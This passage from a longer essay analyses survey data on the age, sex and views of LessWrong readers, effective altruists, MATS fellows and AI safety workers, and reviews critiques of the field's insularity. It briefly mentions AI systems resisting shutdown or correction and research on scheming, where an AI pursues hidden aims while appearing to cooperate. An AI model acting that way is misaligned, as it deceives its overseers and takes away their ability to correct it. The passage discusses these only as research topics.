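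Autism is another possible reason, since autistic people are more likely than others to be transgender. If, for illustration, they were five times as likely, and 16% of readers were autistic, as Alexander's 2017 survey suggested, the readers' overall rate would be 1.64 times the rate among non-autistic people (0.84 + 0.16 × 5). This could help explain why the share is high, but not why it grew, unless autism had also become more common among readers.

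Transgender people may also stay because other members accept them, or may hear of LessWrong from transgender friends. The census has no question that would test either explanation, and its totals do not separate people who transitioned before they found LessWrong from people who transitioned later.

It is easier to explain why transgender women outnumber transgender men. The three censuses counted 52 transgender women and five transgender men, a ratio of about ten to one, but respondents who were male at birth also outnumbered those who were female at birth by nearly nine to one (899 to 102). About 5.8% of respondents who were male at birth were transgender women, and 4.9% of those who were female at birth were transgender men. These rates are nearly equal, though the second is very rough because it is based on only five people. LessWrong's general shortage of people who were female at birth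 is enough to account for most of the imbalance.

### An older readership

The average respondent was 27 or 28 in every survey from 2009 to 2016. In *2022 Survey Results*, Screwtape contrasted a college campus, where the average age hardly changes because new students replace those who leave, with a pop singer's fans, who grow older along with her. LessWrong had been more like the campus, and he thought people still found it and then aged out of it. But the share of respondents in their twenties fell from about 60% in 2011 to 49% in 2022 and 43% in 2023.

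If nobody had joined or left the community after the 2014 survey, respondents' average age would have been nearly 38 by 2024. It was 32, so many younger people must have joined. To see whether newcomers have been getting older, one can subtract respondents' average time in the community from their average age, which gives roughly the average age at which they joined.

| | 2012 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
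|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 27.8 | 30.1 | 30.5 | 32.0 |
| Mean years in the community | 2.2 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| Approximate age at joining | 25.6 | 24.0 | 24.5 | 25.4 |

Between 2012 and 2024, respondents' average age rose by 4.2 years and their average time in the community by 4.4 years. The typical age at joining has therefore hardly changed, and respondents are older because more of them joined long ago. Some of this was inevitable, since Overcoming Bias was only six years old in 2012 and nobody could have been in the community for ten years. In 2024, more than a fifth of respondents had been in it that long.

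A change among recent arrivals might not show up in the averages. If people who joined in 2010 were unusually young and people who joined in 2024 were unusually old, they would offset each other. Heavy users, who are overrepresented in the census, may also have joined earlier than most readers.

The rate of ageing also depends on turnover. If each year new readers replace a share *r* of the old ones, and are *g* years younger on average than the people they replace, the average age changes by about 1 − *r* × *g* years, because everyone else gets a year older. The average age rose by about 0.17 years annually between 2011 and 2014, which makes *r* × *g* about 0.83. It rose by 0.43 years annually between 2014 and 2024, which makes *r* × *g* about 0.57. If newcomers were about four years younger than leavers throughout, annual turnover fell from roughly 20% to 14%. The four-year gap is an assumption,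 but people seem to join at much the same age as before, so slower turnover is a likelier reason for the change than a smaller age gap.

Screwtape compared how long respondents to each census had been in the community. In 2022 there was a peak at about 16 years, which goes back to the start of Overcoming Bias. The peak moved to longer times in the next two censuses, probably because it consisted of the same people. All three censuses also had a peak at two years, which must have consisted of different people each time. In both 2023 and 2024, a little over half of respondents had found the community within the previous five years.

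Ageing alone can't explain the jump from 30.5 to 32.0 in a single year, because a group that nobody joined or left would age by only one year. The jump is just outside its margin of error, and the loss of 230 first-time respondents could easily account for it. Students' share of the sample also fell, from 26% to 19%. An ageing readership would have fewer students over the longer run anyway, and students had made up around 40% of respondents between 2011 and 2014.

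### Country, race and opinions

The United States now accounts for about half of respondents, compared with 54.7% in 2014. Canada, Germany and Britain each accounted for roughly 6% or 7% in the last two censuses, in 2023 and 2024. English was the main language of about 71% of respondents in both years, followed by German in 2023 and Russian in 2024.

The white, non-Hispanic share has fallen from 86.1% in 2014 to 79.3% across the three recent censuses. The drop is larger than chance would produce, though the answer options for race have changed again since then. East Asian respondents made up 4.6% and people from the Indian subcontinent 3.9%, a little more than in 2016. There is no sign of growth in the number of black respondents.

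Screwtape remarked that LessWrong looks vaguely like a doctoral programme in computer science, but women's share of American computer science students is about twice their share in the census.

He has also asked about opinions that might affect how welcome people feel. In 2022, respondents rated feminism at 3.4 on average, on a scale from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable), and at least half gave it a 4 or 5. They rated "human biodiversity", a term usually used for the belief that races differ genetically in traits such as intelligence, at 2.9, and at least a quarter gave it a 4 or 5. In 2023, respondents slightly disagreed on average that gender ratios in income and work show there is still a lot of sexism (2.8 out of 5).

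A woman who wrote anonymously in 2012 thought LessWrong's readers voted down anything that sounded feminist. The 2022 ratings suggest that readers weren't generally hostile to feminism, but they come from 158 volunteers ten years later, and a few hostile voters can still lower a comment's score. Sympathy for "human biodiversity" could plausibly put off some black readers, but the census isn't a good way to find out because it reaches only people who stayed.

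### Jobs and relationships

Several of the women who spoke to TIME in 2023 objected to the mixing of jobs, sex and friendship in effective altruism. The 2024 LessWrong census gives some idea of how common this is among the site's readers. Of the respondents, 9% had been in a romantic relationship with someone they met through the community, and another 4.5% had a partner who joined later. About 13% had definitely found a job or an employee through it. One in five preferred polyamory, although only 15 of 270 had more than one partner at the time.

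Even fewer respondents lived close to the community. In 2023, 12% said they met its members in person in everyday life "all the time", and 6% had spent years in the Californian community.

Most respondents, then, use LessWrong mainly as a website. Complaints about housing, dating and careers concern a much smaller group, about which the census has little data. The 2023 census had 58 respondents who were female at birth. If 12% of them belonged to this group, that would be about seven women, too few to show whether women in it have different experiences from men. Low overall figures for dating or shared work don't show that problems within the group are rare.

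### Astral Codex Ten readers and the general population

Alexander's reader survey is still far larger, though responses fell from 7,341 in 2022 to 5,982 in 2024 and 5,975 in 2025. Subscribers get it by email, so its response count depends less on promotion than LessWrong's does.

Despite the survey's size, its public data gives less detail about individuals. Alexander rounded ages to the nearest ten years in the public data for Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2024*, deleted the more detailed ethnicity question and some questions about sex, and removed countries with fewer than ten respondents. Rounded ages still give a fair average because most of the errors cancel out, but nobody can use them to follow people born in a particular year from one survey to the next, as Screwtape tried to do with LessWrong. *ACX Survey Results 2025* keeps similar limits on the public file, though Alexander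 offers fuller data to people who email him with a good reason.

A November 2025 analysis compared the blog's readers with respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of randomly sampled American adults. Of the readers, 12.1% were female and 50.6% had a graduate or professional degree. About half of American adults are women, and around one in seven has a degree at that level.

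The education gap is harder to interpret. The blog has readers in many countries with different degree systems, and the American public includes 18-year-olds who haven't had time to earn a degree and retired people who grew up when fewer people earned one. A fairer comparison would match only the American readers by age with General Social Survey respondents. Age and country matter less for the sex ratio, because women make up roughly half of adults at most ages and in most countries.

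Response bias could explain only part of the gap. If women who read the blog were half as likely as men to answer, their true share would be about 21.6%, still well below 50%.

The paid workers of 2017, a useful third group, included about 0.47 women for each man, compared with about 0.14 among the blog's readers. The readers therefore show a sevenfold shortage of women relative to the general public, but a shortage of only about three and a half times relative to the workers. The comparison with the workers is rough, because there were only 100 of them and they answered eight years before the comparison. But it is a better measure of what might be peculiar to the blog, because the workers, like the readers, were people who fill in online surveys.

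In 2024, 31% of LessWrong's respondents had a postgraduate degree, well below the figure for the blog. The blog's readers in 2017 were already older than LessWrong's in 2016, which probably explains part of the difference. The sex ratios are much closer. The blog's respondents were 12.1% female, and the comparable LessWrong figure is 10.2% if "female" refers to sex at birth or 14.0% if it refers to gender.

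### Newcomers who come for AI

DirectedEvolution (2026), in *No comment*, describes LessWrong as declining and saturated with posts about AI. The author suspects several causes, including that the AI boom attracts newcomers who care about AI and not about rationality. If so, the site's make-up could be changing in ways the older surveys wouldn't predict.

The census figures up to 2024 don't show such an influx. The share of respondents who worked or studied in AI fell from 18.0% in 2022 to 15.6% in 2023 and 15.4% in 2024. People who had been in the community for a year or less made up 11% of respondents in 2022 and 10% in 2024. The share who had read all or nearly all of the Sequences stayed at about four in ten across the three years, whereas an influx of newcomers with no interest in rationality should have lowered it.

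But people who visit LessWrong only for AI research may see little reason to take a census of the rationalist community. Screwtape ignores most of the AI posts himself, and supposes that some other readers ignore everything else. In 2023, he asked respondents what they liked most and least about the site, and AI content was a common answer to both questions. The latest of these figures also date from almost two years before DirectedEvolution's post, so they can't rule out a change in 2025 or 2026.

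## 2022 to 2026: who works in AI safety

In the 2024 LessWrong census, 260 people answered a question about whether they belonged to the AI alignment community. Of these, 62 (23.8%) counted themselves members and another 75 (28.8%) said "sorta", so more than half felt some connection with the field. If people like these filled most AI safety jobs, the field would be about as male as LessWrong.

The census gives the share of LessWrong's readers who are involved in alignment, so it can't show what share of AI safety workers read LessWrong. Some of the 62 respondents who counted themselves members of the alignment community may only follow it, and only 41 respondents worked or studied in AI of any kind. Even if all 62 had worked in AI safety, they would have made up less than 6% of the field's workforce on the most detailed recent estimate. At the census's overall sex ratio, about five of the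 62 would have been female at birth, too few to tell whether women on LessWrong are more or less likely than men to take up alignment.

### The size of the field

A member of the EA Forum estimated the size of the field by listing AI safety organisations and estimating how many full-time staff each one has. The total was about 400 in 2022, including 300 in technical research. By September 2025 it was about 1,100, with 620 in technical research and 489 in policy, governance and advocacy. A curve fitted to the years since 2010 shows the technical workforce growing 21% a year. Going from 400 to 1,100 in three years would mean the whole field grew 40% a year, but some of that increase may come from a more complete list of organisations.

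The author found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then looked at their websites and guessed how many of their staff worked on safety. The technical list includes Apart Research twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in another. The count also includes 25 people at a Cambridge institute, but an employee there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. An academic working on technical safety objected that the list leaves out many people whose employers don't call themselves AI safety organisations, and expected this undercount to outweigh the overcounting. The total is probably too low, but nobody knows by how much.

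No better headcount exists for 2026, but the number of people trying to enter the field has become very large. According to a spring 2026 review of hiring needs, 2,000 to 2,500 people were expected to complete AI safety research fellowships that year, about twice the estimated 2025 workforce. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The figures are rough, because the reviewer relied on unpublished research and had been in AI safety for only four months. But they suggest that the make-up of the field could change quickly if enough fellows find jobs.

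### Effective altruists

Many people reach AI safety through effective altruism, which has a much larger survey than LessWrong's. The EA Survey is also opt-in, and its organisers suspect that it underrepresents people who are less involved. In 2024 it had 2,078 respondents, of whom 1,916 gave a gender. Of those, 68.8% were men, 26.3% were women, 4% were non-binary, and the rest described themselves in other ways. Women were more than twice as common as in that year's LessWrong census, where 11.7% identified as women.

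Women made up 29.3% of EA Survey respondents in 2022 and 26.3% in 2024. This fall of 3.0 percentage points is slightly larger than its margin of error of 2.5 points, but far fewer people took part in 2024. The number who gave a gender dropped by 41% from 3,245, including a 39% drop among men and a 47% drop among women.

People can stop taking a survey without leaving the movement, so these figures don't show that women were leaving effective altruism faster than men. When the organisers traced individuals from one survey to the next, they could not find roughly three quarters of the 2022 respondents in the 2024 data, so the two surveys reached mostly different people. The share of women has been between 26% and 30% in every survey since 2017.

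Women are more common among people who joined recently than among those who joined years ago. The movement may now recruit more women, women may leave sooner than men, or both. The London attendance records fit the second explanation, since women there were about two thirds as likely as men to continue at each stage. The organisers left the question for a later analysis.

The EA and LessWrong communities are very similar in race and age. In the 2024 EA Survey, 75% of respondents were white, down from 81.5% in 2020, and 10.3% were Asian. Their average age was 32.4 and their median age was 31, almost exactly the same as on LessWrong. Respondents who joined EA recently were about 28 on average when they joined, compared with about 25 in its early years, while the typical age at joining LessWrong has hardly changed.

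The EA Survey asked people which universities they had attended, not which degrees they held. Of the 1,652 people who named at least one university, nearly 80% had attended one ranked in the world's top 200, and almost 30% had attended one in the top 25. Oxford was the most common, followed by Cambridge and Harvard. These results partly reflect where EA groups recruit.

Men were more likely than women to plan a career in research, and women were more likely to choose communication, community building or helping to run organisations. AI safety needs people in all these roles, so counting only researchers would probably make the field look more male than it is.

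### Applicants and fellows at MATS

The best evidence on who enters the field comes from MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. It has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021, and about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. If that share holds for all 500, about 400 former fellows work in the field, more than a third of the 2025 headcount. This means that MATS has trained a large share of the workforce, or that the headcount misses many people, or probably both.

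*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reported nine men for every woman among about 125 alignment researchers. MATS replied the same year with its own gender ratios. Its winter 2023–24 programme had 4.6 male applicants for each female applicant, and four male fellows for each female fellow. Counting only men and women, 17.9% of applicants and 20% of fellows were women.

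Women therefore did slightly better than men in selection, but in a group of 60 fellows, the difference between 17.9% and 20% is about one woman. Selection didn't create the imbalance, because the applicants were already as lopsided as the fellows. To get four men for each woman from an evenly split pool of applicants, MATS would have had to accept men at four times the rate of women.

A few months later, women made up 27.8% of applicants to the summer 2024 programme, or one for every 2.6 men. MATS saw this as a sign of a large recent change in who was entering AI safety. That may be right, but wider publicity or different research topics could have had the same effect on a single round of applications. MATS didn't give the ratio among the fellows it accepted that summer in the same reply.

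The mentors were far more male than the fellows, with 12 male mentors for each female mentor in winter 2023–24. Most mentors had been in the field longer, so there may have been fewer women in it when they joined. Women may also have left sooner, or been less likely to reach a position from which they could mentor. The ratios don't show which of these explanations is right, and with so few female mentors, one or two more would have changed the figure substantially.

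### Other people who work in AI

AI safety draws on the wider AI workforce, which is mostly male too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses LinkedIn profiles to estimate that women made up 34.3% of AI workers in the United States and 30.3% in Britain in 2025. In most of the countries it covers, the gender ratio has barely changed since 2016, even though the workforce has grown.

Many people in that broad group do work that has little in common with alignment research. People who publish AI research or release datasets and models are a closer match. According to Stanford HAI, women make up 27.7% of these people in the United States, a share that has also changed little over the years.

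Hiring figures are lower. According to Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026), LinkedIn found that women got 26% of new AI jobs in the United States in 2025, compared with half of new jobs in other occupations. CIO Dive puts women's share at 18% for jobs titled "member of technical staff", a common title in AI labs. WomenTech Network's *Women in AI Statistics 2026* (2026), a compilation of published figures, reports that women received 51 of the 295 American doctorates in AI research in 2024, or 17.3%.

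Women hold 34.3% of AI jobs but get only 26% of new ones. WomenTech Network points out that the first figure covers everyone LinkedIn classes as an AI professional, while the second covers only people who started an AI job that year. If both used the same definition of AI work, women's overall share should be falling unless men were leaving faster than women. It has stayed flat, so the definitions probably differ.

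Because MATS gave ratios instead of percentages, the table puts every group on that scale. The LessWrong figure counts people by gender identity.

| Group | Date | Men for each woman |
|---|---|---|
| MATS mentors | Winter 2023–24 | 12 |
| LessWrong census | 2024 | 6.9 |
| New American AI doctorates | 2024 | 4.8 |
| MATS applicants | Winter 2023–24 | 4.6 |
| American hires as "member of technical staff" | 2025 | 4.6 |
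| MATS fellows | Winter 2023–24 | 4 |
| All American hires for AI roles | 2025 | 2.8 |
| MATS applicants | Summer 2024 | 2.6 |
| EA Survey | 2024 | 2.6 |
| American AI authors and inventors | 2025 | 2.6 |
| American AI workers on LinkedIn | 2025 | 1.9 |

The MATS applicants were less male than LessWrong's readers in both rounds. Their ratio of men to women was the same as that of technical hires at AI companies in the winter, and the same as that of effective altruists and people who publish AI research in the summer. The LessWrong ratio is uncertain because it is based on 32 women, but it is still 5.6 to 1 when the 2022, 2023 and 2024 censuses are combined.

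Any programme that recruited from technical AI would start with about the same gender ratio, so the shortage of women among people trying to enter AI safety can be explained without LessWrong. The forum could still have had an influence, since a field concerned with the public good might otherwise have attracted more women than AI does in general. These ratios also cover only two rounds of one programme, MATS.

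### Where the imbalance arises

Women could drop out at any of several stages on the way to an AI safety job, starting with becoming interested in the field. Few LessWrong readers are women, and the share is higher among effective altruists, but there are no figures for how many men and women in the wider AI workforce have considered working on safety. If women in AI were as interested in safety as men, the gender imbalance in AI safety would come almost entirely from the imbalance in AI as a whole.

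Women made up just under 18% of applicants to MATS in winter 2023–24. Interested women may have been less likely than interested men to apply, or few women may have been interested to begin with. The share of women was almost the same among those selected.

About 80% of MATS alumni work in AI safety, but MATS doesn't publish separate figures for men and women. There are no figures by gender for hiring, retention or promotion at AI safety organisations. Policy and governance, which accounts for over 40% of the estimated workforce, has no published gender ratio either. The mentors are very heavily male, which makes it plausible that the share of women falls at these later stages, but is equally consistent with the field having been much more male ten years ago.

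A better ratio among newcomers would take time to spread. Suppose women made up 15% of the 1,100 people in the field and 28% of the next 500 hired. Their overall share would then rise to only 19%:

(0.15 × 1,100 + 0.28 × 500) / 1,600 = 305 / 1,600 = 0.19

The 15% is an assumption, but other reasonable values would give a similar result. The pace also depends on whether organisations hire newcomers. According to the 2026 review of hiring needs, organisations mainly wanted experienced researchers who could work without much supervision, and had too few senior people to train junior ones. That favours people who joined when the field was smaller, a group that probably had a higher proportion of men.

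The existing community is likely to have the most influence on jobs outside research. The review found that organisations could hire lawyers and accountants from anywhere, but wanted people who already understood AI safety to run programmes or recruit staff, and often had to find them inside the community. Few fellowships train people for such jobs, so the reviewer thought personal connections were the most promising way in. Hiring through friends changes a group's make-up only slowly, as on LessWrong. But women in the EA Survey were more likely than men to want this kind of work, so this part of the field could also have the most women.

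### The San Francisco Bay Area and London

LessWrong's readers live in many countries, but AI safety jobs are mostly in a few cities. MATS (2026) based its autumn 2026 fellowship mainly in Berkeley and London. Governance jobs also bring people to Washington and Brussels, since staff need to be near the officials they hope to influence.

There is no count of AI safety workers by city, but the 2025 list of organisations allows a rough one. Six organisations based in the Bay Area (Anthropic, METR, Goodfire, OpenAI, Stanford's Center for AI Safety and Constellation) have about 163 of the listed staff. Three based in London (the UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI) have about 155. Together, these nine organisations employ 29% of the listed staff, and both areas have many smaller organisations. The count assigns everyone to their employer's main office,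 so it puts some people in the wrong city. The figures for the large AI companies are also among the least certain on the list.

China is the most obvious gap. Five Chinese groups on the list have a total of 45 staff, or 4% of everyone counted, while Stanford HAI attributes 17.8% of the world's AI publications in 2024 to China and 7.3% to the United States. A smaller share of China's AI research may be about safety, but one critic of the list suggested searching Chinese research institutes for missing organisations. The 4% partly reflects which organisations an English-speaking author is likely to find.

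Where people work is also a poor guide to where they come from. The United States gains more AI workers through migration than it loses, according to Stanford HAI, and London's employers recruit internationally too. There are no figures for the nationalities of AI safety workers. Some government jobs require citizenship or a security clearance, while research fellowships can accept people from many countries if they can travel.

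MATS has offered remote places, but fellows who spend the roughly ten weeks in Berkeley or London meet researchers who might later hire them. People with young children may find it hard to move for that long. In LessWrong's 2024 census, 83% of respondents had no children, so most did not have this obstacle. It is unknown whether the need to move deters more women than men, though MATS could find out by asking people who start an application and don't finish it.

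The concentration also means that people in AI safety often see their colleagues outside work. Several of the women who spoke to TIME had criticised this overlap between work and social life. A researcher who falls out with someone influential in a small community may have few other employers nearby, and leaving the community can mean leaving the city.

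## 2023 to 2026: whether the make-up of the group changes what AI safety argues about

A shortage of women in AI safety could be bad for the women it deters without changing any of the field's conclusions. The field's critics think its make-up does affect its conclusions, because people with similar training, friends and funders tend to choose the same problems, overlook the same harms and trust the same kinds of evidence, and then hire others like themselves.

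The make-up of the group almost certainly affects what AI safety argues about to some degree. Researchers choose problems they know how to work on, so a field full of programmers will do a lot of programming. Experience also affects which harms come to mind. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the Overthink podcast, Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, gives the example of hiring software trained on the CVs of white men from elite universities. Someone rejected by that software has a reason to think about this risk that a successful programmer may not have. It is harder to show that such effects are large, or that they have much to do with the number of women.

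### What people notice

Standpoint theory is the philosophical version of the idea that social position affects what people notice. Feminist philosophers, including Nancy Hartsock, developed it in the 1970s and 1980s. They argued that people with less power often understand a social arrangement better than those with more power, because they have to. A servant needs to know her employer's moods and habits, while the employer can get by knowing almost nothing about hers.

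The modest version of the claim, that people in different positions come across different evidence, is hard to dispute. For example, a man at a LessWrong meetup asked a young woman whether someone had dragged her there. He saw nothing wrong with the question, but the woman listening did.

The main objection to the stronger version, that having less power gives people a better understanding, is that people in the same position often disagree. The women who wrote for Daenerys in 2012 gave conflicting accounts of LessWrong, so being a woman there can't have been enough to show any of them who was right. Defenders reply that nobody gets a standpoint automatically, and that a group has to work it out by comparing experiences and asking what caused them. That explains the disagreement, but social position still can't determine which group has done this well.

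The theory also suits some questions about AI better than others. People who are often stopped by the police may know a good deal about how officers would use face recognition, but it's hard to see how anyone's social position could reveal whether a future AI system will resist being switched off. Social position could still affect how much people trust a company's promise that its system won't resist.

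### Whether diverse groups find better answers

Another argument for diversity concerns problem-solving rather than power. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, use a mathematical model to argue that a randomly chosen team can do better than a team of the best individuals, because the best individuals tend to resemble each other and so get stuck at the same points in a problem.

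Each problem solver in the model starts from some possible solution and either moves to a better one or stays put. Its ability is the average value of the solutions it reaches, over all starting points. The smallest example has three solutions, worth 1, 2 and 3, and two solvers, A and B:

| Starting value | A reaches | B reaches | A and B together | Two copies of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
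| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 2.67 | 2.33 | 3.00 | 2.67 |

A is the better solver, but adding a second copy of A doesn't help, because it also gets stuck at 2. Adding B makes the team perfect, even though B is weaker than A.

The general theorem assumes that no solver always finds the best solution, that for every other solution there is some solver who can improve on it, and that one solver is better on average than all the others. The mathematician Abigail Thompson explains the proof with a die. Suppose there are six kinds of solver, and someone rolls the die 50 times to choose a team. The chance that any kind is missing is below 0.1%, so the team will almost certainly find the best solution from every starting point. Now suppose someone rolls the die 10,000 times and keeps the best 50 solvers. They will almost certainly all be copies of the top solver, so they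 will sometimes fail to find the best solution.

Thompson objects in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that this does little more than restate the assumptions. It compares a team containing every kind of solver with a team made up of copies of one solver, which isn't a choice employers face. Hong and Page had also run a computer simulation, in which ten random solvers from a pool of 6,840 did better than the ten best. Thompson got the same result when she repeated it. But teams that she chose to be as different as possible did worse than the typical random team, which counts against the view that difference was the cause.

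Other research suggests the result is less robust than it looked. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) changes the assumptions and derives a rival theorem in which ability beats diversity. Reijula and Kuorikoski, in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, accept that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but find that Hong and Page's models can't reliably show when. In other simulations, the best performers did better when good solutions lay close to other good solutions. Diverse teams regained the advantage when there were more methods to draw on, but nobody knows which of these conditions alignment resembles.

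In the model, "diversity" means different ways of searching for an answer. A team of men trained in economics, biology and law might be more diverse in this sense than a team of computer scientists with equal numbers of men and women. The theorem supports recruiting more women into AI safety only if they approach the field's problems differently from the men already there.

### What the critics object to

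The best-known critics write more about institutions and ideas than about sex ratios. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues describe the field as an epistemic community, a group with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They trace its ideas to effective altruism, the study of threats to humanity's survival, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. They examine the field's web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They describe an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads the forums, takes a job building language models and spends her free time on safety papers posted by other forum members.

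In the podcast, Ahmed says the members she studied came mostly from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. They read the same few books and posted research without peer review, and others quickly built on it. She found most of her interviewees earnest and wouldn't dismiss all their work. But she thinks they have ruled out some remedies in advance. They assume companies will keep selling AI everywhere, so they seldom ask where people could do without it, and they consider disputes over copyright or hate speech too short-term.

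In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023), Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, makes a similar point about politics. He fears that once everyone agrees on wanting "safe AI", campaigners will be left arguing about audits and risk assessments, with no room to challenge surveillance or workers' loss of power.

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson called the technical agenda of AI safety inadequate. They argued that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the present and future dangers of advanced AI. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI models. AI companies were cutting the teams that dealt with harm from their existing products, while saying they were investing heavily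 in safety research.

So they took the future dangers seriously but disagreed with the field about method. That leaves room for cooperation, and in November 2023 Lazar helped organise a meeting to test that. It brought AI safety researchers together with people who work on fairness, accountability and transparency, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). But a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers on AI safety and AI ethics found that researchers connected mainly within their own field and that links between the fields were fragile.

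Part of the disagreement is about the word "safety". *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) starts from the simple definition that AI safety is any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI. By that definition, someone who studies wrongful arrests caused by face recognition works in AI safety. The paper points out that researchers in the field tend to define their goal more narrowly, as preventing catastrophes from future systems. A narrow definition also affects surveys and headcounts, because it leaves out many people who work on present harms, whose sex ratio may be different.

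Other critics focus more on geography. Brookings' *A new writing series* describes the dominant discussion of AI safety as distinctly Western and says it often favours abstract future scenarios over harms to marginalised people. The field's jobs are concentrated in a few Western cities, but many Western critics of AI safety have chosen other priorities, which suggests that geography isn't the main cause.

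### The charge of eugenics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, make the most severe criticism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their argument from Gebru's institute, DAIR, traces the push to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task, to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. "TESCREAL" stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres think the eugenics movement's racism and sexism remain widespread among people trying to build AGI, and that these people use talk of safety to avoid answering for the harm they do.

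In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) sets out Gebru and Torres's evidence. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to improve on human nature. The seven movements share many members and combine hopes of paradise with fears of apocalypse. Gebru and Torres also quote offensive remarks by prominent figures, point to support for Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and intelligence, and connect the interest in IQ with early eugenics.

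The LessWrong census offers limited support for this argument through its IQ questions and respondents' mixed ratings of "human biodiversity". The ratings show no shared doctrine, and they can't show that such attitudes led anyone to build AGI, since the companies also stood to make enormous profits.

Gebru and Torres have another argument that doesn't depend on this history or on who started transhumanism. Engineers test a bridge or a medicine for a particular use. A system meant to do everything has no particular use, so nobody can design a complete set of tests for it. They conclude that companies should build systems with well-defined purposes.

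### Whether it matters who makes an argument

The same goes for arguments that AI could cause human extinction. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is a mistake called the genetic fallacy. Whether a powerful AI system with the wrong goals would resist correction doesn't depend on the gender or location of the person who raised the concern.

Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, also denies that the seven movements form a single ideology. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Gebru and Torres put both Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen in the bundle, though Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely and Andreessen thinks delay would cause deaths. Brennan believes the real dispute is about facts, because whether people worry more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they expect AI to threaten extinction within 30 years,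 not on their philosophy.

Brennan concedes that people in Silicon Valley share assumptions they no longer notice, because they mostly talk to each other. This matters because people have to judge the chance of extinction within 30 years from incomplete evidence, and they rely partly on the judgement of people they trust.

A forum's arguments can mislead in the same way as an opt-in survey's answers. Even if every argument is sound, counterarguments may be missing because the people who might have made them never joined. That is a reason to look for the missing arguments, though not to reject any particular one already made.

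Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* uses research on scheming, in which an AI system pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate, as an example. A group of researchers warned that studies of scheming might repeat the mistakes of scientists who tried to teach apes language some 50 years ago and read too much into the animals' behaviour. Most of the papers on scheming came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected dangerous AI soon. The critics wanted stricter experiments because they took the risk seriously. Better controls would help however diverse the authors were, but an outsider is more likely to notice when a control is missing.

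Many people outside the group share its central worry, having reached it by different routes. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines could come to dominate people, according to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. That was 41 years before Yudkowsky launched his first mailing list. In 2016, the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre at Berkeley to work on the problem. Even Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, according to Brennan.

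Opinion polls are weaker evidence of independent agreement. Ahmed says that the AI safety community has set up its own polling organisations, whose figures on how many people expect AI to kill everyone go to journalists and politicians. A poll with a random sample and fair wording can be accurate whoever funds it. But the funder chooses the questions, and someone who agrees that extinction is possible may still worry more about losing a job. Comparing concern between women and men, or between countries, requires the same wording for everyone, and ideally a question that lets people rank extinction against other harms.

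### What male and female researchers think

The most direct evidence on whether women in the field hold different views comes from the survey by AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research. The company posted the survey on LessWrong in spring 2024 and promised to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. About 125 alignment researchers answered questions about their personality, moral values and views on the field.

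The respondents included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and 18% helped to lead an alignment organisation. One reader suspected that people with little involvement and time to spare were overrepresented. The organisers replied that about 80% of the respondents had funding for their work, and around 75% had been doing it for more than a year. Their reply addresses that concern, but AE Studio recruited on LessWrong, so the survey will have missed researchers who never look at the site.

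Berg and colleagues found that women were slightly less likely than men to see alignment as a matter of controlling AI rather than coexisting with it. Women were also more likely to want the field to draw on other disciplines, and slightly less likely to think that alignment researchers need a background in computer science, mathematics, physics or engineering.

The critics would predict differences of this kind, about what the field is for and who belongs in it, but the evidence for them is weak. The sample was 84% male, with about 105 men and only about 12 women. A survey with those numbers has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 0.85 standard deviations, which is large for a question of opinion. Small samples usually miss smaller differences and exaggerate the ones they find. The survey also asked about many topics, so a few of the differences could be due to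 chance.

Alexander's survey of his blog's readers would be a better size for this. With around 720 women among its respondents, it could detect a difference of 0.11 standard deviations on any question about AI. But most of the readers don't work in the field. A study of researchers would need to recruit through employers and fellowships as well as LessWrong.

More than 55% of all respondents agreed that alignment should be more multidisciplinary. Women were less than a tenth of the sample, so most of those who agreed must have been men. Respondents had expected their colleagues to be less keen. The field may therefore have been slow to bring in psychologists and lawyers partly because its members misjudged each other's views, and a survey could correct that mistake without changing who is in the field.

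Respondents' political views were even more lopsided than their sex ratio. About 55% called themselves progressive to some degree, and only four were conservative. Berg and colleagues also predicted researchers' opinions better than chance from their personality and moral values. How much someone valued liberty was the best predictor of whether they supported pausing or greatly slowing AI development. If that holds more widely, recruiting more conservatives or libertarians could change the field's policy arguments more than recruiting women with the same politics as the men.

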